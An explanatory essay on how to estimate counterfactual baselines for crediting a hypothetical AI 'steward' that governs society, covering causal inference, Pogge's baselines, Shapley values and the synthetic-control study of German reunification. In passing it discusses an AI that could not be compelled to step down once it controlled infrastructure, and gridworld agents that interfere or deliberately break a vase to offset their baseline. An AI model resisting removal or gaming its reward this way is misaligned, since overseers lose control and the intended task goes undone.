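# Counterfactual baselines for crediting civilizational outcomes to an AI steward

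## What it means to credit an AI steward with an outcome

An AI steward is an AI system that makes most of a society's high-stakes decisions and whose purpose is to benefit the people it governs. The handover is the moment or period when those decisions pass from people to the steward. If life improves afterwards, how much of the improvement people owe to the steward depends on how things would have gone without it. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the value that an outcome indicator (a measured quantity such as child mortality or income per person) would have had with no steward in charge. Credit is the difference between the observed outcome and the baseline, with the sign chosen so that a positive figure means an improvement on the baseline. Child mortality below its baseline therefore counts as a gain.

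No AI governs a society in this sense today. The nearest case, a small one, is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in 2025. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as the first virtual minister anywhere. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online portal, and Rama gave it a brief in public procurement. A year later its role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), and the head of the procurement agency described the project as "still in development". Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* he promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. A purchasing tool that people can audit does not govern a society, so what we know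 about crediting rulers with outcomes comes from studies of human governments and programmes, and applying it to an AI is an inference.

### The argument from results

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026; the pen name of Matthew Adelstein) argues that AIs could come to surpass people in virtue, intellectual competence and speed of decision, and that they should then make most high-stakes decisions. He has in mind AIs that would keep thinking about moral questions and revising their values, and he is very worried about AIs that would lock in this century's moral beliefs.

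Much of this is an argument from results. One of his replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people is that, on a number of plausible views, a way of making decisions is as good as the decisions it produces, whoever makes them. Voters already pass most decisions to representatives. This reply probably won't persuade readers who value self-government for its own sake. Those who accept it still face an empirical question, because "good results" means results better than some others, and the essay relies on that comparison in at least three places.

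According to the argument for handoff, the future is likely to be poor by default, so handoff "must only beat the alternative". The steward therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but nobody can tell whether it has met this standard by looking at the steward alone. Its results have to be compared with how well people would have done without it, so a fairly miserable century under its rule could pass and a splendid one could fail.

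Bentham's Bulldog gives a very low estimate of the alternative's value. He compares an optimal world, which runs on the right values; a compromise world, which runs on a bargain among reasonable moral views; and an unguided world, which resembles the present one and which nobody steers by any particular set of values. He expects the unguided world if people stay in charge. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. Together, these guesses put the human-run default at under 1% of the value of the optimal world.

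On those numbers, a handover that reached only the compromise world would still be worth more than ten times the default. But if the second tenth were a half, the advantage would shrink to a factor of two, even though the steward did nothing differently. The size of the claim therefore depends mostly on the baseline. The figures are guesses, as he says himself, and open to dispute. They also concern the use of resources in space and the welfare of enormous numbers of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), so they can't be used to estimate child mortality in the tenth year of a steward's rule.

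Before a handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. He also wants them to have stable preferences, skill in philosophy, a willingness to keep revising their values, and enough intelligence for the decisions in question. They should build a track record, first by making good low-stakes decisions, such as those involved in running a company, and then by advising people while people still make the high-stakes ones. When a reader on the essay's page at Forethought doubted that an AI could reason morally at all, he stressed that his claim is conditional on guarantees that it can.

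An AI's track record has to be judged against a baseline. Suppose an AI runs a company for a year and profits rise by 8%. If profits at similar firms under human managers rose by 12%, the result counts against the AI. Performance is harder to score when an AI only advises, because each decision then mixes human and machine judgement, and a fair assessment depends on what the same people would have decided without the AI.

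A steward's record of results matters more because moral reasoning is hard to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he thinks it reasonably likely that AIs can learn to do philosophy well. People who cannot assess a steward's ethics can still measure deaths and incomes, but to judge the steward by those figures, they need to know what to compare them with.

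### The missing outcome

Statisticians have a compact notation for the comparison. Take one society, one indicator and one date. Let Y(1) be the value of the indicator on that date with the steward in charge, and Y(0) its value on the same date without the steward. Then

credit = Y(1) − Y(0)

with the sign reversed for indicators, such as mortality, where lower is better. Y(1) and Y(0) are potential outcomes: each could have come about, and only one does. *Before* the handover both are forecasts. Afterwards Y(1) turns into a matter of record and Y(0) does not.

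The World Bank handbook *Impact evaluation in practice* explains the idea with pocket money. A boy receives an extra $12 and eats six candies. If he had a perfect clone who received nothing extra and ate four, the effect of the money would be two candies. No such clone exists, and even identical twins differ in ways that matter.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit (the patient, school or society on which the cause acts), so nobody can observe the effect. Better measurement doesn't help, because even a flawless census of a society under a steward would measure Y(1) exactly but leave Y(0) unobserved.

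Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, which people tend to forget when they talk about rulers. "The effect of the steward" is undefined until we specify what would have governed in the steward's place, such as a weak government, a capable one, or people with AI advisers. Each alternative gives a different Y(0), and so a different credit for the same observed history.

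### What a control group does

The usual workaround is to estimate an average effect over many units rather than the effect on any single one. Some units receive the treatment, and the outcomes of a control group that does not receive it stand in for the missing Y(0). This works only if the groups are comparable. *Impact evaluation in practice* requires that they would match on average without the programme, that they would respond to it in the same way, and that nothing else affects only one group.

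Groups that form on their own rarely match. Suppose some provinces of a country adopt a steward, which adds exactly one year to life expectancy there. The adopters are the richer provinces, where people would have lived to 76 without the steward, against 72 elsewhere. An observer who compares the two groups sees 77 against 72 and reports a gain of five years, but four of those years come from a difference that would have existed anyway.

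Holland gives the general formula. Write S = 1 for units with the treatment, S = 0 for units without it, E for an average, and T for the effect, which for simplicity is the same on every unit. Then

observed difference = T + { E[Y(0) | S = 1] − E[Y(0) | S = 0] }

The term in braces is the gap there would have been between the groups if no unit had received the treatment. In the example, it is 76 − 72 = 4.

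Randomization removes that gap. If a lottery decides which provinces get a steward, the assignment is independent of everything about them, including their wealth, the quality of their hospitals, and anything nobody measured. Rich and poor provinces then get stewards at about the same rate, and the term in braces is zero apart from chance differences, which average out with enough provinces. Holland adds the condition that the population must be large in some sense and cannot consist of one or two units.

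### Why a steward of all humanity has no control group

A steward of all humanity leaves a population of exactly one. No lottery can split a single world into two groups. The World Bank handbook has an invented child, Miss Unique, whose background and genes nobody else shares. The remedy for her is to stop asking about her alone and to study a large group of children in her position, and humanity has no such group to join. (A human world government would raise the same difficulty, so this part of the problem owes nothing to AI.)

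When a steward rules every country, we can't observe Y(0), the outcome without the steward, in any of them. If it ruled only some countries, we could compare them with the others, though its rule might well affect those too.

The remaining option is to compare the world with itself at different times, as people do when they learn what a light switch does by turning it off, on and off again. Holland says this inference assumes temporal stability, meaning that the outcome without the treatment is the same whenever it is measured, and causal transience, meaning that earlier exposure to the treatment doesn't affect later measurements. A light bulb comes close to meeting both assumptions, but a society doesn't. Child mortality changes over the decades whoever governs, which violates temporal stability. Causal transience fails too, because a people who took power back after a generation under a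 steward would inherit its institutions and technology, and might be badly out of practice at governing themselves.

People might also never take back control. Bentham's Bulldog discusses the worry that a handover is irreversible, and recommends that an early one include a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which people could retake control. In his interview with Forethought, he and the host discuss the opposite option, which is to "tie ourselves to the mast" so that people can't retake control. One reader of the essay had an AI write a critique of it and posted it on the same Forethought page. If the critique is right that no legal mechanism could compel a far more intelligent system to step down once it controlled the infrastructure, control would change hands only once.

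Holland thought causal inference was still possible where direct observation fails, because people can know things that bear on a value they will never see. But their conclusions also depend on assumptions that usually nobody can test. With a single world and no random assignment, the conclusions depend almost entirely on those assumptions.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five at the time of the handover, and that 25 do twenty years later. Suppose also that the evaluator knows what the later rate would have been in two other scenarios, which no real evaluator could know. It would have fallen to 32 if the policies of the handover year had stayed in force. Under the human-led baseline, in which people kept governing and changing their policies with AI as a tool or adviser, it would have fallen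 to 22.

| Claim | What to compare 25 with | Result per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Things improved | 40, the rate at the handover | 15 fewer deaths |
| The steward improved them | 32, the rate under unchanged policies | a credit of 7 |
| The steward did better than people would have | 22, the human-led baseline | a shortfall of 3 |

All the results in the table describe the same twenty years. A defender of the steward could truthfully report the 15 or the 7, and a listener could easily conclude that people had been right to hand over control, even though 3 more children in every 1,000 were dying than would have died under continued human government.

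Anyone can check from records alone whether things improved under an AI steward, but not whether the steward caused the improvement. *Impact evaluation in practice* gives the example of a trainee whose income rises after a vocational course but might have risen anyway, through the trainee's own efforts or a better labour market. A steward can also deserve credit when things get worse. If a pandemic raises child mortality from 40 to 45, but it would have reached 60 without the steward, the steward's credit is 15.

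Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handover by comparing the steward with a world that people continue to run. His argument therefore requires showing that the steward would do better than people would. It isn't enough to show that the death rate falls under the steward, or that the steward does better than current policies would if they never changed.

To test whether a steward deserves credit for an outcome, an evaluator has to specify which world without the steward is the comparison, then estimate the indicators in that world. She can base the estimate on countries outside the steward's rule, if any remain, on the trend before the handover, or on a simulation. She also has to check whether the estimate is too pessimistic, because a baseline set too low gives the steward too much credit. Some of the evidence she needs exists only while people still govern, so collection has to start before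 the handover.

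## Choosing the world to compare against

An evaluator who asks how things would have gone without the steward has at least five worlds to choose from. Suppose an index of how well people live is 100 at the handover and 120 after twenty years under the steward. The table gives an invented index value for each of the five worlds and the credit the steward would get from each comparison.

| World without the steward | Question for the evaluator | Index | Credit |
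|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays as it was at the handover | Did life improve? | 100 | +20 |
| People govern with no advanced AI | Are people better off than if advanced AI had never arrived? | 112 | +8 |
| People govern with AI as a tool or adviser | Did handing over the decisions pay off? | 125 | −5 |
| Another, worse AI governs | Was this steward better than its rival? | 70 | +50 |
| People govern as well as they feasibly could | How far is the steward from the best human government? | 140 | −20 |

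The frozen world is appealing mainly because its figure of 100 is on record and needs no estimate. But using it as the baseline credits the steward with the 12 points that people would have gained without any AI.

The world without advanced AI is at least familiar, since nearly everything we know about how societies develop comes from it. It is the right comparison for judging whether advanced AI has been good for people on the whole. However, a society that can build a steward can also build AI advisers, and it would presumably go on using them if it kept control. Comparing the steward's results with that world's 112 therefore credits the steward with gains that people would have made with those advisers.

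As in the earlier example of child mortality, only comparison with the human-led baseline shows a shortfall. The 20-point rise is the sum of 12 points people would have gained without AI, 13 more they would have gained with AI tools, and a loss of 5 from the handover. The human-led world is also what people gave up. If they already had AI advisers before the handover, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends, the obvious alternative was to keep using them.

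The evaluator still has to decide what tools these people would have had. If their AI advisers are much less capable than the steward, the comparison mixes the effect of having a more capable AI with the effect of letting it make the decisions. Giving them advisers as capable as the steward would isolate the effect of handing over the decisions.

A comparison with a worse AI makes sense if some AI was going to take over anyway. Bentham's Bulldog worries, for instance, about amoral, profit-maximizing AIs gaining control of most of the world's resources. Usually, though, a takeover of that kind would be only a possibility, and the evaluator should weight it by its probability. Suppose that without the steward, the worse AI would have taken over with probability p, and that people would otherwise have stayed in charge with their tools. The expected baseline is then

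125 − 55p

which equals 120 when p is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that probability the steward has a shortfall, and above it the steward earns positive credit. The verdict on twenty years of government can therefore turn on whether someone puts the risk of a bad takeover at 5% or 15%, and that person may have reasons to prefer the higher figure.

The best that people could feasibly have done is a much more demanding standard. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. His distribution includes futures that AI systems run, so an evaluator would have to restrict it to those in which people govern. He also expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one, so almost any government would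 fail by this standard. The comparison helps show how much room for improvement there is, but a steward could fall far below the best feasible human government and still do much better than people would in fact have done.

### Benefit and preemption

Moral philosophers call the idea behind these subtractions the counterfactual comparative account. As *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) states it, an event benefits someone to the extent that she would have been worse off without it, and harms her to the extent that she would have been better off. Richens and Thompson offer what they describe as the first formal definition of harm and benefit in causal models. They also show that a definition based only on what actually happened will fail to identify harmful actions in some situations.

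The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces a result that a second cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose the steward orders a vaccination campaign that saves 10,000 children, and the health ministry would have run the same campaign in the same month if the steward had not. No child is better off than she would have been without the steward, so on the counterfactual account the steward did not benefit any of them, though most people would say that it saved their lives.

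Comparing an act with what would otherwise have happened is more troubling when the act is harmful. In an example philosophers often discuss, an angry man chokes someone, and only his training in anger management keeps him from dismembering his victim. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, so on this account the choking is harmless. A steward that imprisons dissidents would have the same excuse if the alternative were an AI that would have killed them. Critics of the account object that the angry man could have left his victim alone, even though he wouldn't have. They judge him against what was possible, which is why the evaluator's list should include the best feasible world, even though it is such a demanding standard.

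Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version of the counterfactual account that he believes solves the preemption problem. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, traces the problem to judging every act by the same criterion. He argues that a situation raises a question about what would be good for someone, and that only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a rival view, that an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off, and defines "worse off" relative to a historical baseline.

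An evaluator of a handover can ignore most of this philosophical dispute. It matters if she wants to know whether the steward deserves thanks for the vaccinations. But people deciding whether to keep the steward want to know what difference it makes, and the steward makes none if the ministry would have vaccinated the same children in the same month. Thieme's point is still useful to her. If the question is whether people should have kept control, the relevant alternative is a world in which they did.

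Peet and Pitcovski raise a different objection, that there may be no definite fact about what would have happened. They argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event extremely indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The only way they see to avoid this is a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios. In practice, an evaluator can treat the baseline as a probability distribution over outcomes, so that 125 is an average over the ways human government might have gone. She should also report the probability that people would have ended up below 120. A shortfall of 5 is a much weaker argument against the handover if that probability is 40% than if it is 2%.

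### Pogge's baselines

A similar argument about baselines runs through the philosophy of global poverty. Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, replies to Mathias Risse, who had asked whether the global system of states harms poorer societies. They discuss three baselines:

- The historical baseline compares the present with earlier centuries.
- The hypothetical baseline is a present in which Europeans never conquered and colonized other continents.
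- The state-of-nature baseline is a world in which humankind had settled into a condition like the one John Locke described, without governments.

Risse rejects comparisons with a world without conquest and with a state of nature as too speculative. That leaves him comparing the present with the past, and he finds enormous improvements in human well-being. A steward's defender could likewise say that we can't know how a human-led world would have fared, and point to the rise from 100 to 120.

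Pogge welcomes the scepticism. He replies that if nobody can make such comparisons, nobody can use them to defend the existing order either. Similarly, a steward's defender who says that the human-led world is unknowable can't also claim that the steward has done better than humans would have.

Pogge argues against the historical baseline with a parallel from 1845, when slavery was legal in much of the United States. Even if the proportion of slaves in the population had been shrinking, slaves had been eating better, and brutal treatment had been declining, he says, a slave's claim to freedom would have been just as strong. Past improvement likewise doesn't answer the complaint of people whose suffering is avoidable now. He adds that the size of the improvement depends on the measure. By World Bank figures, the number of people living on less than $2 a day rose slightly between 1987 and 2004,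 from 2,497 million to 2,505 million, while their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%.

His own baseline is a just world. On his account, affluent countries harm the global poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. To avoid arguments about what justice requires, he requires only that the order fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. This is close to the best-feasible baseline, but it sets a floor for each person rather than a maximum for the whole.

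Under Pogge's standard, a steward could beat every human rival on average income and still do wrong if it left a minority in misery that it could easily have relieved. This is a serious complaint that a comparison of averages would miss. But people might have treated the minority no better, so an evaluator looking for a shortfall still needs the human-led baseline.

### Baselines in research on side effects

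AI safety researchers ran into the choice of baseline on a much smaller scale, when they tried to keep artificial agents from doing needless damage in the course of a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the agent's surroundings, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tried three baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares.

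The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, the agent had to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state. Under two of the three measures of deviation, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help it reach its goal. The researchers call this interference. A steward rewarded for keeping the world as it was at the handover would have a similar reason to block changes that people wanted.

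The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty for deviating, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behaviour called offsetting.

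The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed damage, the penalty compares simulated futures with and without the latest action, with the agent inactive from then on in both cases. Every version of the penalty with this baseline performed well in the vase test.

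The first version of Krakovna and her colleagues' paper measured deviation by how much harder it became for the agent to reach other states. Alexander Turner and colleagues built on this in 2019 by measuring how well the agent could still pursue other goals, and they compared each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and her colleagues then adopted a variant of that baseline in a revised version of their paper. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and their exact method requires too much computation for anything more complex than a gridworld.

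They also point out a flaw in the stepwise baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. A crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

If people lose the habit of governing after a generation under an AI steward, switching it off might be a disaster, and almost any decision it makes would look beneficial by comparison. This is an inference from toy worlds, and nobody has tested it on a society. But it suggests that an evaluator judging the handover should start the alternative history at the handover, when people could still govern. She also can't use plain inaction as the alternative, because inaction in a gridworld means that the agent is off and nobody replaces it, whereas in the human-led world people govern.

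### Creating a good or bringing it forward

In the vaccination example the ministry would have acted in the same month as the steward. More often the second cause would have come later, and then the steward has brought a good forward without being the only possible source of it. If people would have reached the same good k years later, and it is worth b a year, then

credit = k × b

Suppose the steward introduces a cure that saves 50,000 lives a year, and people would have found it four years later. The steward's credit is 200,000 lives. An evaluator who assumes that people would never have found the cure will count a million lives over twenty years, five times the correct number. If she compares the worlds with and without the steward only in the twentieth year, deaths from the disease are the same in both, and the steward seems to have achieved nothing. So she should add up the difference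 in deaths between the two worlds year by year. If the cure led to further discoveries, those may also have come early, and she should count the extra years of benefit from them.

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to find k even for a single scientific result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial system that scientists have adapted for gene editing.) According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, and one of them noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this type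 of analysis. That suggests k is very small if a scientist was about to run the search, but large if nobody was.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the system since he first came across the enzymes in 2022. He said that more than a year before the announcement, his group had found the pattern that Anthropic presented as Claude's key contribution. The group had not published it. If a paper was nearly ready, Claude brought the finding forward by the time the paper would have taken to appear, which may be only a few months.

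Much of the argument was about where Claude's idea came from. Mestre had shared drafts and unpublished results with Claude, and he feared that Anthropic had used them in training. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. Mestre told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested.

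Whether Claude learned from the Copenhagen group matters a great deal for originality but hardly affects k, because the group's own paper would have come out at about the same time either way.

The case also shows that "without the AI" can be ambiguous. Mestre began his research a year before Anthropic released Claude, but for the past three years his group had used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. "I completely switched my way of doing science," he told the New York Times (reprinted in The Irish Times). His group was therefore an example of people using AI as a tool. In a world with no Claude at all, its paper would probably have taken longer, making k larger. As for b, nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so having the result early could bring no benefit.

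### Dividing credit between joint causes

When an outcome needs several contributors, it is hard to say how much of it each is responsible for. In one project, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find evidence that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, barrel-shaped protein structures whose function is unknown. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous financial resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

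Subtracting a baseline credits each contributor with everything that would have been missing without it. Philosophers and lawyers call this the but-for test. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge (2007) describes how it works with blame. Supporters of the United Nations sanctions on Iraq before 2003 could say that people would have suffered less if Saddam Hussein had spent less on palaces and the military. Hussein could say that without the sanctions his spending would have deprived nobody, and the two claims can both be true of the same suffering.

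When applied to benefits, the but-for test can credit two parties with saving the same lives. Suppose that a steward and a human health service fight an epidemic together and save 10,000 people. The health service alone would have saved 4,000, and the steward alone 2,000. The test therefore credits the steward with the 6,000 people who would have died without it, and the health service with 8,000. Those credits add up to 14,000, which is 4,000 more than the number of people saved.

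In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that avoids this double counting. Each party's credit, called its Shapley value, is the amount it adds when the parties join the effort one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the steward comes first, it adds 2,000 lives and the health service then adds 8,000. If the health service comes first, it adds 4,000 and the steward then adds 6,000. Averaging the two orders gives the steward 4,000 lives and the health service 6,000. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is 10,000.

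The Shapley value also gives a more natural answer in cases of preemption. If either the steward or the ministry would have vaccinated all 10,000 children alone, the but-for test credits neither, although the children are alive because of the campaign. The Shapley value credits the steward and the ministry with 5,000 children each.

This makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to share out praise or prize money, but a poor guide to whether people should keep a steward. In the epidemic, they would lose 6,000 lives without the steward, more than its Shapley value of 4,000. In the vaccination case, they would lose none, though its Shapley value is 5,000. The Shapley value is also harder to estimate. The but-for credit requires one unobserved number, the lives the health service would have saved alone, while the Shapley value also requires the number the steward would have saved alone. With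 ten contributors, an evaluator would need a figure for each of the 1,023 groups they could form, and would have observed only one.

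## Comparing with countries the steward does not govern

If the steward governs some countries while people still govern the others, the evaluator can try to estimate the missing Y(0) from the death rates and incomes recorded each year in the human-governed countries. Her choice of countries also determines which counterfactual she estimates. Countries whose governments use AI as a tool or adviser give her something close to the human-led baseline. If she uses countries with hardly any AI, she is estimating a world without it, and the comparison overstates the steward's contribution.

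### From one neighbour to a weighted average

The simplest method is difference-in-differences. The evaluator measures how much an indicator changed in one comparison country over the period and assumes that, without the steward, the governed country would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. David Card and Alan Krueger used the method in 1994 to study how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected fast-food jobs, with Pennsylvania as the comparison. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, objects that researchers who use this method often choose the comparison informally, because two places seem alike.

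Some invented figures show how much the choice can matter. They are deaths before age five per 1,000 children in a governed country and three others.

| Country | 20 years before handover | 10 years before | At handover | 10 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed | 62 | 48 | 33 | 21 |
| A | 60 | 44 | 30 | 22 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

After the handover, mortality fell by 8 in country A, 10 in B and 5 in C. If it had fallen by as much in the governed country as in A, it would have reached 25, which gives the steward a credit of 4. Using B instead gives a credit of 2, and using C gives 7. An evaluator who hopes the steward did well can probably find reasons why C is the natural comparison. She should hesitate, because in the decade before the handover mortality fell by 15 in the governed country and only 10 in C.

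Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, removes most of the evaluator's choice over which country to use for comparison. It replaces the single neighbour with a weighted average of several countries. Abadie argues that when the units are few and large, as countries are, a combination often resembles the affected unit better than any single one does.

The evaluator starts by choosing an indicator and a donor pool, the set of unaffected countries from which she can build the comparison. The indicator should be a rate or an amount per person, since an average of countries can't match the total output of a country larger than all of them. The donors should be countries where the same forces drive the indicator and that had no major shocks of their own during the period.

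She then looks for weights. Call the governed country 1 and the donors 2 to J + 1, and let X stand for the characteristics she wants to match, such as past mortality, income and schooling. She picks the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

The weights must be nonnegative and add up to one. The number vₕ sets how much characteristic h counts in the comparison. To choose these values, an analyst can split the years before the handover in two, fit the weights on the earlier half using different values of v, and keep the values whose weights best predict outcomes in the later half.

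Finally she carries the weighted average forward past the handover and subtracts it:

τ = Y₁ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ

Here Y₁ is the observed outcome in the governed country, and the sum is the counterfactual baseline. In the example, weights of 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C reproduce all three earlier figures exactly. At the handover, for instance, 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 33. Ten years later the same weights give

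0.5 × 22 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 25

so τ is 21 − 25 = −4. Lower mortality is better, so the steward's credit is 4 deaths per 1,000.

The evaluator can compute the weights using only figures from before the handover. She can publish the weights on the day the steward takes over, so nobody can accuse her of trying several baselines and keeping the one she liked.

### Placebo tests

A gap of 4 means little until she knows how large a gap would appear without a steward. In a placebo test, she runs the same calculation on a country or a date without a handover. She pretends A was the governed country, builds a synthetic A from the remaining donors, and records the gap. Then she does the same for B and C. If countries that never had a steward show gaps as large as the governed country's, she has no reason to credit the steward with the governed country's gap.

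Some countries are hard to match even before the handover, and a large gap afterwards is then no surprise. Abadie and his co-authors correct for this by dividing the typical size of the gap after the event by its typical size before. (The "typical size" is the square root of the mean squared gap.) With rⱼ for this ratio in country j, the p-value is

p = (number of countries with rⱼ ≥ r₁) / (J + 1)

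where the count includes the governed country itself. This is the chance of a ratio at least as large as the governed country's if the label "governed" had fallen on one of the countries at random.

The smallest possible p-value with J donors is therefore 1/(J + 1). With three donors it is 1/4, however good the steward's results are. To reach the conventional 5% threshold, the evaluator needs at least nineteen donors, so a steward that already governs most of the world can't pass this test.

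### German reunification

The best-known application to a whole country concerns West Germany, which merged with East Germany in October 1990. East Germany's income per person was about a third of West Germany's, and many people feared that West German taxpayers would pay for the merger. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, which Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller drafted in 2011 and published in 2015, estimates what the merger cost West Germans. They corrected the paper in 2025, in an *Erratum* and a *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*.

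They began with the 24 countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of industrialized economies, in 1990. They left out Luxembourg and Iceland because they were small and peculiar, and Turkey because it was much poorer than the rest. They also left out Finland and Sweden, which had financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland, which had a boom. The final version also omits Canada, leaving sixteen donors, eleven of which received a weight of zero. Synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands.

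The match on the characteristics they used to predict growth was close. The donor average in the table weights all sixteen donors by population.

| Before reunification | Donor average | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (dollars) | 15,038 | 15,809 | 15,802 |
| Investment rate (%) | 25.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Schooling | 44.4 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Inflation rate (%) | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
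| Trade openness | 35.3 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Industry share (%) | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.4 |

The only visible mismatch is in inflation, because West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample and no average of the other countries could be that low. For income, which matters most here, the researchers gave the procedure only the 1981–1990 average, but the result followed West German income back to 1960. Incomes in rich countries move together, and Abadie says the method relies on this co-movement.

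For about two years after reunification, income per person in West Germany stayed close to that in synthetic West Germany and was slightly higher, perhaps because eastern demand gave West German firms a brief boom. From 1992 the real West Germany fell behind, and the gap kept growing. By 2003 income per person was about 12% higher in synthetic West Germany.

The researchers then ran placebo tests with false reunification dates, 1970 and 1980 in the draft and 1975 in the final version, and no noticeable gap opened after any of them. They also repeated the analysis for each donor as if it had been the country that reunified. West Germany had the largest ratio of the seventeen countries, so p is 1/17, or about 0.06, the lowest value possible with sixteen donors.

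On this evidence, reunification looks like a clear and large cost to West Germans. Ten years of scrutiny have not overturned the estimate, but they have made it less certain.

Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, noticed that the study reported incomes as constant dollars when they were in current dollars, which include inflation. Abadie and colleagues acknowledged the mislabelling. The 12% gap is unaffected, because dividing both lines by the same price index does not change their ratio. But the published average loss of about $1,600 a year needs careful interpretation, since part of it is inflation.

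Adjusting for inflation weakened the placebo test result more. When Abadie and colleagues reran the test with inflation removed, West Germany still came first, but its ratio fell from around 15 to around 4. This is probably because the ratio divides by the early mismatches, which looked tiny in 1960s dollars because prices were low.

One of Francis's two further complaints was that the researchers had removed countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate West Germany's loss. In the draft, Finland, Sweden and Ireland get zero weight in synthetic West Germany even when they are in the pool, which partly answers this complaint. But donors also serve as placebos, so a country in a deep financial crisis might have had a larger ratio than West Germany's and ranked first instead.

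Francis's other complaint is about comparing real incomes between countries, which requires a reference year for prices. He repeated the study with every reference year from 1960 to 2003, and only 8 of the 44 runs gave a p-value below 0.10. When he ranked the countries as the original study did, at least one country that had not reunified appeared more disturbed than West Germany in most of the runs. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller have published a response. Their own reruns, which use a single American price index for every country, gave nearly the same results as the original.

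Klößner and colleagues, in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, tested how far the result depends on technical choices. They got different answers from different software packages, and even from the same data in a different order, because more than one set of values for v fitted equally well. The main estimate barely changed, but several of the checks on it changed substantially. They also found that the results depended particularly on one donor, the United States. The online tutorial *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals* calculates a range that should contain the baseline 99% of the time. West German income falls below that range in 7 of the 13 years after reunification.

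Reunification very probably reduced West Germans' income, and 12% is a reasonable estimate of how much by 2003. It is much less certain that the loss can be distinguished from the ordinary ups and downs of rich countries. An evaluator of a steward should expect to do worse, because this was a favourable case, with thirty years of good records, sixteen similar countries, and an event that almost nobody had expected two years earlier.

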